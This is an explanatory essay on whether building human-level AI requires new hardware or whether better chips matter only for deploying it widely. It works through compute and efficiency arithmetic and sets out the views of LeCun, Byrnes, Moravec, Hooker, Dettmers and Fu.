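# Does human-level AI need better hardware, or does only its widespread use need it?

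## What the question asks

Human-level AI could do the cognitive work people do, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can build it on today's computer chips. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman suggested to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that building it might need "some hardware innovation too". LeCun agreed, "if we want to make it ubiquitous", and gave power consumption as his reason. Shortly before, he had called scale "necessary but not sufficient".

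If only the widespread use of human-level AI needs better hardware, researchers could develop it on chips that companies already own, mainly through better algorithms. Progress in chip design would then determine only how many people can use it. But if developing it also needs better hardware, AI research may have to wait for the chip industry.

### Better chips, more chips, different devices

Nearly all leading AI systems run on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, named for the graphics chips they descend from. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI computing, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

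"Hardware" in this debate can mean a better chip, which does more calculation per dollar or per unit of electricity. It can also mean more chips of an existing design, or a different kind of device that calculates by other physical means, such as adding up electric currents instead of switching between zeros and ones as present chips do. Better chips and different devices count as hardware innovation, but buying more of an existing chip does not, however large the order.

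Both better chips and more chips have contributed to the growth of AI. Epoch AI separated the sources of growth in the computation used to train the largest models since 2018. Each year, chips became about 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Because these rates multiply, their contributions are best compared using logarithms. By that measure, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth, and more chips and longer runs account for the rest.

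A single purchase can include both more chips and better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips from one quarter of 2026 to the next, while the chips' combined computing power doubled. The average chip in the second batch was therefore about a fifth more powerful.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 3.2. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a machine does each second. A person with a pocket calculator does about one per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does on the order of 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros). The person would need about thirty million years to do what the chip does in a second. "Compute" means the amount of calculation an AI system uses or has available.

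Price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts the dollars for inflation. A more expensive chip can have better price-performance. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, while its 2016 predecessor, the P100, cost $5,700, but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. That makes it roughly a hundred times as powerful per chip.

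Energy efficiency is the amount of computation a chip performs per joule of electricity. Because one watt is one joule per second, a chip's FLOP/s per watt equals its FLOP per joule. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in a common number format, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years.

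Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches last year's result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) measured efficiency this way for image recognition and found that it doubled roughly every nine months.

Progress in chips and progress in algorithms partly overlap. Part of the gain in chip speed came from lower-precision arithmetic. AI developers first found that models still worked with numbers of 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32, and chip designers then built circuits that handle the shorter numbers faster. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput.

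### A first system and many copies

Training is the one-time computation that produces a model, and its size is a total, in FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. It requires computation at some rate, in FLOP/s, for as long as anyone uses the model. A copy is one running instance of the model, working at roughly the pace of one person.

Training a human-level system could take many chips even if running many copies of it takes no more. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a developer trains such a system on 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at full speed for a hundred days, for a total of close to 10²⁷ FLOP. If one copy of the finished model needs one chip, the developer can run 100,000 copies on the same chips the day training ends.

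A million copies would need a million chips. Epoch AI puts the power draw of an AI chip at full load at about 1,000 watts, so a million chips would draw a gigawatt, close to the capacity of today's largest AI data centres. A billion copies would draw 1,000 gigawatts, but all the world's AI data centres together had reached only tens of gigawatts by late 2025. Chips ten times as energy-efficient would cut the power needed for a billion copies to 100 gigawatts. They would not affect whether the first system exists, since on these assumptions it already does.

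These figures depend on how many chips each copy needs. If a copy needs 10,000 chips, the developer's building can run ten copies, and a million copies would need ten billion chips. FLOP/s is also only a rough guide to how many copies a chip can serve, because running a model depends on memory and communication between chips too. In Epoch AI's data, the capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

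### Where a hundredfold gain can come from

Researchers combine the factors in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = money spent × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The product of the first two factors is physical compute, the number of FLOP that chips actually carry out. The last factor is a number without units, set to 1 at some reference date. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) contains an early version of this split, with three parts: money and parallelism together, hardware efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency.

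Compute per dollar is price-performance multiplied by time. A chip that costs $30,000 and does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Over a year of constant use, that comes to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, leaving out electricity, buildings and idle hours. This is the starting point for a developer who spends $10 million and wants a hundred times more effective compute.

| Route | Money spent | Compute per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Hardware innovation? |
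|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | |
| More of the same chips | $1 billion | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 | 10²⁷ FLOP | No |
| Better chips or a different device | $10 million | 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Yes |
| Better algorithms | $10 million | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 100 | 10²⁷ FLOP | No |

Every route reaches the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations, and only one involves hardware innovation. With better algorithms, the chips still carry out only 10²⁵ operations, but the developer gets a result that would have taken 10²⁷ with the older algorithms.

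Spending on training and algorithmic efficiency are both growing faster than chip performance per dollar. Training costs for leading models have been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate they would rise a hundredfold in under four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency, which would give a hundredfold gain in a little over four years. Epoch AI measures a 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar since 2023, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take between eleven and twelve years. At the older estimate of about 30% a year, it would take more than seventeen. These are all extrapolations, and the one for training costs is the least certain, because a hundredfold rise from a billion-dollar training run means a run that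 costs a hundred billion dollars.

The growth in physical compute should roughly equal the growth in spending (3.5) times the growth in performance per dollar (1.49). The product is 5.2, close to Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year.

Where electricity is the scarce input, the formula can use joules instead of dollars. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. More electricity accounts for a factor of three in that yearly growth, and better chips account for a factor of about 1.3.

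One problem with the formula is that compute per dollar can rise without any innovation, because the price of a chip includes the seller's margin. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on the same line of chips bought about a quarter more performance in 2025 than in 2023.

Hardware and software improvements also differ in timing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that a software improvement raises the output of every chip already installed, while a hardware improvement reaches only the chips that companies buy afterwards. A company that already owns many chips therefore gains from a better algorithm as soon as its engineers put it to use, but gains from a better chip only as fast as it can replace or add to its stock. The table doesn't show this difference because it is based on a developer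 that starts with money and no chips.

Effective compute is also a relative measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) ties it to how well a chosen model does on a chosen test. A method that halves the compute needed to predict text may have a smaller or larger effect on the ability to plan a research project. A hundredfold gain on one test therefore doesn't show that human-level AI is a hundred times closer.

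### Necessary, sufficient, prerequisite

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it produces the result by itself. Fuel is necessary for a drive across the country but not sufficient, because the car also needs a driver. Similarly, the claim that scale is necessary but not sufficient means that human-level AI requires a great deal of compute, but compute alone will not produce it. A prerequisite is a necessary condition that has to be met first. Better hardware is a prerequisite for human-level AI if nobody can build even one such system until chip makers deliver better chips.

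Human-level AI could need a large amount of compute without needing new chips. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer with a billion dollars can buy that amount at the prices in the table. If it takes 10³⁰, the same chips still suffice in principle, for a trillion dollars. At 10³⁴, the bill is ten thousand trillion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year, so developers would need better algorithms, better chips or both. Whether human-level AI requires better hardware thus depends on how much compute it takes, how far algorithms can reduce that amount, and how much money and electricity are available.

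Better chips would plainly help, so the question is whether the first human-level system needs them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper computation. An access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher one. The same improvement produces both, so a better chip speeds up both the development of a first system and the spread of later copies. LeCun's division requires that the first system be achievable even without the performance effect of new chips. It also requires a definition of "human-level" that leaves out price, and some definitions require that the system work as cheaply as a person.

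There are three positions on this question. LeCun's answer suggests the first, that hardware matters only for widespread use. On this view, new algorithms can produce the first human-level system on chips of the present kind, and better chips determine how many copies can run and who can use them. Others hold that better hardware must come first, because even after likely gains in algorithms, human-level AI would need more compute than anyone could buy or power with present chips. The third position is that companies can reach human-level AI with existing hardware by buying more chips, running them for longer and refining their current methods.

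## The view that hardware matters only for spread

LeCun bases this view on what current AI systems cannot do. Most of them build on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he named four abilities he considers essential to human and animal intelligence: understanding the physical world, remembering things for a long time, reasoning, and planning. He said LLMs either lack these abilities or have them only "in a very primitive way". If he is right, training a larger LLM on more chips would improve its text prediction but leave these abilities missing or primitive.

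In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun defines human-level AI as systems with "all the capabilities of humans, perhaps better in some domains". This definition sets no limit on running costs, so a machine that met it would count even if it cost a billion dollars a year to run.

### Why more compute would not supply what is missing

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. This works because the vocabulary is finite. For video, researchers have no useful way to represent the probabilities of all possible next frames. When a camera pans around a room, for example, nobody can predict the texture of a carpet that has not yet come into view. LeCun said that he and his colleagues had tried for about ten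 years to train systems to predict video, and called the result "a complete failure". According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he explains that such a model produces a blurry average of the possible outcomes.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Its encoders are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation. Engineers feed them a full image and a damaged copy, and train a predictor to work out the full image's representation from the damaged copy's. The system never has to redraw the carpet, so the encoder can leave it out. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without tracking individual molecules. But an encoder can make prediction trivial by giving the same numbers for every input, which makes the representation useless.

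A world model adds actions to this scheme. It predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action, so a machine can try out sequences of actions in the model and choose one that reaches its goal. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun says that a pure LLM does no such search and goes from input to output with a fixed number of computations.

But search can use up any amount of compute. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun recalls the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s whose inventors had not realised how fast search problems grow. Suppose a planner has ten options at each step. A twenty-step plan has 10²⁰ possible versions, and a computer a thousand times as powerful can look only three steps further ahead. If a better representation turns the twenty small steps into two large ones, with ten options each, only a hundred versions remain.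 LeCun therefore wants models with several levels, where the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. In 2024 he put the training text of an LLM at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He estimated that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second, or fifty times as much as the LLM. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that most of what people know comes from dealing with the physical world and has little to do with language. The Next Web reports that at a 2026 conference he put all the text on the internet at 10¹⁴ bytes and the child's visual intake at about the same. Without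 the fiftyfold gap, the argument depends on his claim about what text leaves out, which byte counts cannot test.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which works on world models. He remains critical of LLMs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs are "pas un chemin viable" (not a viable path) to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and its work on LLMs, called present systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence.

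The list of four missing abilities has held up less well. In 2024 LeCun said that LLMs "certainly can't plan". In the conversation with Manyika, he grants that some systems reason by producing many candidate answers and having a second network pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search, however, and says that such systems are no longer pure LLMs. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, interprets the same development differently. At a Financial Times event in November 2025 (transcript from The Singju Post), he said that people should stop calling these systems language models, because developers now train them to act in many steps. In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) goes further and treats LLMs as a special case of world models, with a continuous path from one to the other. If engineers can add search and memory to an LLM piece by piece, it becomes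 hard to tell "present methods" from "new ideas", and the benchmark results of 2026 make it harder.

LeCun's argument is stronger about the physical world. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data. As evidence, he notes that there are no household robots, and no cars that can learn to drive in twenty hours, as a teenager does.

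### What one copy would draw

At the Financial Times event, LeCun separated spread from invention more clearly than he had in 2024. He said that once everyone carries an AI assistant, serving them all will take an enormous amount of computation, so the money now going into data centres "is not wasted". But he said human-level intelligence needs "a few breakthroughs", and progress towards it is "not just a question of more infrastructure". His remark about data centres concerned assistants based on current LLMs, however. His argument about the spread of human-level AI itself is the one about power consumption in the 2024 interview.

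There he said that a GPU draws half a kilowatt to a kilowatt, a brain runs on about 25 watts, and matching one brain would take something like 100,000 to a million GPUs. He did not explain how he got the GPU number, and other researchers' estimates of the brain's computation are several powers of ten lower. The table shows what his figures imply, using the $30,000 GPU price and the stock of 20 million AI chips mentioned earlier.

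| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per copy | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Power per GPU | 0.5 kW | 1 kW |
| Power per copy | 50 MW | 1 GW |
| Multiple of the brain's 25 watts | 2 million | 40 million |
| Cost of the GPUs for one copy | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Copies that 20 million chips could run | 200 | 20 |
| Power for a million copies | 50,000 GW | 1,000,000 GW |

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts. It could run eighteen copies at the low end of LeCun's range, but at the high end a single copy would need slightly more power than the whole site has. LeCun's figures describe the GPUs of early 2024, however, and chips have become more efficient since. At the 40% yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured, the high-end figure of one gigawatt would have fallen to roughly 430 megawatts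 by now, and the site could run one copy even after powering its cooling.

On these figures, mass use is impossible. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and a million copies would need at least fourteen times that. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one copy would cost between $44 million and $880 million a year, far more than the salary of almost anyone it could replace. If chips' energy efficiency improved by 40% a year, they would take between 43 and 52 years to match the brain's. That explains why LeCun expects to need new components, "perhaps based on different principles".

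Hardware that can run one copy of a human-level system may not be enough to develop it. If the system had to go through the 16,000 waking hours of a four-year-old in real time, one training run would occupy that hardware for nearly two years. Researchers seldom get a new method right on the first attempt, and at that rate they could make very few attempts. They would have to do most of their work on much smaller systems and hope that what they learn carries over.

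### The remark about the brain's computing power

LeCun seems to contradict the division in the same interview. Just over a minute before the exchange about ubiquity, he explained why scale is necessary, saying, "We're still far in terms of compute power" from the human brain. He thought a match might come "in the next couple of decades". If human-level AI needs as much computing power as a brain, and that much is decades away, the first system also has to wait for better hardware.

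The two remarks fit together if "far" refers to the distance between a single chip and a brain. LeCun makes that comparison when he says that one GPU is far below a brain and that "we are off by a huge factor here". The factor is 100,000 to a million, and a rich company can close the gap by buying that many GPUs. Two decades makes more sense as a forecast for one affordable machine than as the time needed for such a purchase. The forecast is still optimistic, since even a 100,000-fold gain in twenty years means doubling about every fourteen months.

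Timing could also reconcile them. LeCun expects the algorithms to take "at least a decade and probably much more". If chips keep improving in the meantime, researchers may never have to wait for hardware, even if the first human-level system needs better chips than those of 2024.

LeCun may also have had a more modest machine in mind, though the 2024 interview gives this reading little support. Fridman's question was about building "AMI", short for advanced machine intelligence, and in the 2024 interview LeCun treated AMI and human-level AI as two names for the same thing. In the conversation with Manyika, he uses the term for the intelligence of animals as well as people. He expects machines as smart as a cat to come before machines as smart as a person, and present chips might be enough for the first but not the second. He did not suggest that a good algorithm could work with less computation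 than a brain uses.

The comparison between one chip and one brain fits the transcript best, because LeCun makes it explicitly and his timeline is compatible with it. But he never says that a large enough cluster could run a human-level system. In his answer about ubiquity, he gives one reason for new hardware without ruling out others, so his words don't fully support a strict division between building human-level AI and spreading it.

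### Byrnes's stronger version

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, gives a 75% chance in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run human-level AI at human speed. His definition requires the system to be able to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. Like LeCun, he does not make low cost part of the definition. His estimate covers only running the system, and it assumes that somebody already knows how to build and train it and has spent a few years making it efficient.

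Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what human-level AI needs, and argues that a program could do the same job with less computation. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator. Programmers who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly as code for a chip. A later note adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990 that ran at 3 megahertz. A program that imitated it perfectly had trouble running at full speed on a PC a thousand times as fast, while less exact imitations had run well on the PCs of the 1990s.

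Byrnes concludes from such cases that he can cut the estimate by "a really big factor", perhaps a hundred, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number. The examples show that exact imitation is wasteful, but they leave open how much of the brain's activity is waste of this kind, because nobody yet knows what method the neurons carry out.

If a gaming PC is enough for human-level AI, such AI doesn't exist yet because nobody has found the algorithm. Byrnes suspects that people who expect far higher hardware requirements assume it doesn't exist yet because it needs more scale, and overlook the possibility that it needs important new ideas. He is "quite confident" that a von Neumann-level system needs such ideas. He allows that a huge LLM with some additions might meet a less demanding standard, in which case the hardware requirement could be huge too.

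Byrnes also considers the opposing view that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, the product of millions of lifetimes, which programmers could not reproduce for a long time. He mostly rejects this view and thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. If he is wrong, and finding the missing algorithm takes as much tuning as evolution did, the search itself would require a great deal of compute.

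LeCun and Byrnes agree that something is missing, but only LeCun's figures make hardware a barrier to spread. If each of Byrnes's copies ran on one graphics card drawing half a kilowatt, a million copies would draw 500 megawatts, about half the capacity of Colossus 2. A billion would draw 500 gigawatts, which is a lot of electricity but at least 100,000 times less than on LeCun's figures. Byrnes reports that Nvidia had already sold some 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly to individuals. Anyone who owned one could run a copy as soon as the program was available, and he expects the technology would be "abundant and ungovernable" without measures like totalitarian surveillance.

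Byrnes considers the objection that the first human-level systems may be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest cluster. This would bring his picture closer to LeCun's, because hardware would restrict the systems' spread for some years, until better versions of the algorithm ran on a PC. Byrnes answers that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group might find the method first and get it working on the machines it has.

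### Nobody has shown the missing algorithm

Both arguments depend on an algorithm that nobody has produced. LeCun would accept this, since he thinks the key ideas are still missing. But the lack of a working system doesn't show whether the right algorithm hasn't been found yet or no algorithm can do the job on present chips. *L'ancien directeur de l'IA chez Meta, Yann LeCun, lève 1 milliard $*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion four months after its founding, without a product. The evidence for his approach so far consists of narrow experiments.

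The most direct support comes from *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). The paper compares training methods for text models by measuring alignment, meaning how far a text model and an image model agree on which items are similar. A JEPA trained on pairs of texts about the same scene needed 21.6 million training samples to reach the alignment that next-word prediction reached with 900 million, or 42 times as many. The paper's best text model, with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 0.184, against 0.154 for an LLM about 660 times as large. On this measure, a better training task made up for having far less data and a far smaller model. But a model can score well on alignment without being able to plan or reason. The paper's theory also leaves out JEPAs that predict the results of actions, and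 LeCun's argument depends on those.

Robot experiments test abilities closer to the ones in question, and their results are mixed. *La-JEPA* (2026) describes compact robot-control models that all beat a 10.4-billion-parameter model on a test called LIBERO-Plus. The larger model is also based on JEPA, so the result doesn't show how JEPA compares with LLMs. On twenty tasks from another test, the mid-sized La-JEPA model succeeded 95.2% of the time under clean conditions and 56.5% when conditions varied at random. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), two small world models completed only 4 and 3 of 50 trials in a simulated task with one cube, and none with two cubes. The paper calls the two-cube result uninformative rather than negative, because models of that size working from such coarse images lacked the basic capability for the task.

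LeCun asks for patience because, he tells Manyika, a new idea can take up to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning, the training of many-layered networks behind today's AI, did. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, explains the delay differently. At the Financial Times event, he recalled training a tiny language model in about 1984 on the same basic principles as today's. He said that modern systems took another forty years because "we didn't have the compute and we didn't have the data", and that researchers at the time did not know this was the problem. Hardware was not all that was missing, since those years also brought new algorithms, including the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs. Hinton's account is still a problem for LeCun, because when a small world model fails today, its designers cannot easily tell whether they need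 a better idea or a bigger computer.

LeCun and Byrnes can both give a better answer by pointing to the brain. It runs on 25 watts, so human intelligence can be produced without a data centre. But the brain runs its algorithm on neurons, and Byrnes accepts that one kind of hardware may suit that algorithm far better than another. If chips suit it badly, the right algorithm could exist and still be too expensive to run on them.

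## The view that better hardware must come first

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI researchers had spent much of the field's history waiting for better machines, because AI programs improve only as fast as researchers get faster computers. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). In robot vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey shading, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

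Faster computers also changed which methods worked. At about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-coded detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful, but the ones that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. As their funding shrank, they bought cheaper models. Falling prices then put computers on more desks, but those computers were no faster. A 1-MIPS machine cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 by 1990. After that, researchers' computers became faster instead of cheaper and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those eight years, programs began to recognise speech and drive across the country.

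Moravec compares chess programming with other AI research. Computer makers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving during the decades when other AI research stalled. He attributes the improvement to a few good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in comments published with the essay. He asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to anyone in the field. If it depends on the typical one, funders could have sped up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec partly agreed. Taking the equipment of 99% of AI groups and giving it to the remaining 1% would have made each program's computer a hundred times as powerful, which he estimated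 would have put them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political backlash would have cut funding by 90%.

Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Many AI researchers avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected computing power to be the obstacle there, and chose problems where they thought the obstacle was a lack of knowledge in their programs. If they were right, Moravec's examples come from the fields where hardware was bound to matter most. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake", since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge. The record of chess and vision programs does not test this claim about the brain.

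Price matters in Moravec's forecast even for the first human-level system. He thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and that those of 2008 would exceed it. But he did not expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he thought AI research would have to wait until the same power cost about $1,000, some time in the 2020s. That assumption was wrong, because companies now spend billions of dollars on AI hardware. Hardware is also already fast enough by Moravec's own estimate of the brain, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, since one H100 does roughly ten times as many operations. Anyone who still argues that better hardware must come first needs either a much higher estimate of the brain's computing power or a reason to think that present chips are the wrong kind.

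### Neural networks on the wrong chips

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker gives a reason of the second kind. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost is the deep neural network. Researchers had backpropagation, the method for adjusting a network's parameters, by 1963, and reinvented it twice. Convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, appeared in 1982, and LeCun and colleagues trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Most of the field did not accept deep networks until after 2010.

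Hooker attributes most of the delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU handles complicated instructions well, but it works through them largely in sequence and fetches data through one narrow channel to memory. A neural network mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, which takes many simple, independent calculations. GPUs suit that work far better because they do many calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

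Essays from the 1980s, which Hooker cites, already argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Engineers built parallel computers in that decade, but most of them suited the logic-based AI then in fashion, and they soon disappeared because they had few customers. In 1992, Moravec tried his robot program on one of them, a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so much time exchanging data that the program never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

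This history shows that a good idea can look like a failure for decades because the available hardware doesn't suit it, which is a reason to doubt that a new algorithm will soon prove itself on today's chips. It also weakens the claim that AI progress needs ever better hardware. If researchers keep the methods that run well on available chips and drop the others, the remaining methods will improve with the chips, whatever intelligence itself requires. For instance, researchers could have dropped a method that needed little arithmetic but ran badly on CPUs, without noticing its value. Hooker concedes that nobody can test this by rerunning history with different machines.

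GPUs also reached AI researchers by luck, through the games industry. A new kind of algorithm may not have suitable hardware available, because chips are now designed around present methods. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers therefore build for models that already sell. Capsule networks, which were designed to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks, use unusual operations that specialised AI chips handle poorly. LeCun's missing algorithm could have the same problem, and its inventors would then need a different chip even if today's chips were nominally fast enough.

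### Dettmers's case that chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, makes the most detailed recent argument that hardware limits AI, and he doubts that the better hardware will ever arrive. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for methods that run models on low-precision numbers. He later disclosed that an AI model wrote over 95% of the essay's text, mostly from his own dictation. He complains that most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) leave out physical work and the resources a system uses, so his standard is stricter than LeCun's.

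Dettmers begins his argument with the difficulty of moving data. A processor can only calculate with numbers that have reached it, and he says the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. Chips therefore keep a small, fast store of data next to the calculating circuits and larger, slower stores further away. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient but improve data movement less. Memory already takes up most of a modern chip's area. Dettmers says engineers could easily put ten exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) on one chip, but they could not supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

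He then claims that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once. His list includes:

- arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers
- tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small grids of numbers
- high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor
- circuits that fetch data while the chip calculates

Dettmers, who has published research on which number formats work best, expects such gains to end. In number formats, for example, little is left to remove below 4 bits, and he says that any further change will trade speed against memory.

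The remaining improvements are in the design of racks, the cabinets in which dozens of GPUs work as one machine. Engineers can still move data between those GPUs faster, but Dettmers expects these gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considers the transformer close to physically optimal, so he expects little help from new network designs.

Dettmers's last argument is that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each fixed step in AI ability takes ten times as much compute as the one before. If chips get 49% more performance per dollar each year, a developer with a constant budget can take one step about every six years. If chips stop improving, the same steps cost $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Dettmers says better GPUs used to offset this growth in cost but no longer do, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

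Better GPUs had stopped offsetting the exponential growth in costs well before he wrote. Training compute has been growing far faster than chips improve, and developers have been paying for most of the difference for years. If chips stopped improving, developers' costs would rise even faster than they already do. How long they can keep paying depends on how many chips they can buy and power, which his essay does not estimate.

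Dettmers also notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai have come close to the best models with far fewer resources. If that is right, progress depends less on compute than it must for the rest of his argument to hold.

### How much capacity is idle

Dan Fu replied within days in an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen", which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is Together AI's vice president for kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. Together AI sells computing power, so he and his employer have a commercial interest in the claim that better software can get much more out of present chips.

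Fu cites model FLOP utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. He says that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20%, and that inference often stays below 10%. Other reports give similarly low figures for training. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, quotes Meta's figure of 390 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU for the largest Llama 4 model. An H100's peak with 8-bit numbers is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so Meta used just under 20% of it. The Information reports that utilisation at xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, was about 11%, according to an internal memo.

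A developer that uses 20% of its chips' peak speed could gain at most a factor of five by using them fully, and one at 11% could gain a factor of nine. No training run gets near 100%, because chips have to wait for data and for each other, so even a doubling would be a good result. Fu also mentions training with 4-bit numbers, which could double the peak speed again.

He also argues that today's models were made with older chips. Axios cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation, makes up about half of all AI computing power. Rubin, the next generation, should be a small fraction of the total in 2026 and more than half in 2027. In Epoch AI's price data, the GB300, a late Blackwell chip, delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

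Together, these factors set a ceiling on what Fu's reply can add for training:

| Source of gain | Largest factor |
|---|---|
| Utilisation from 20% to 100% | 5 |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit training | 2 |
| GB300 instead of H100, per dollar | 2.3 |
| All three | 23 |

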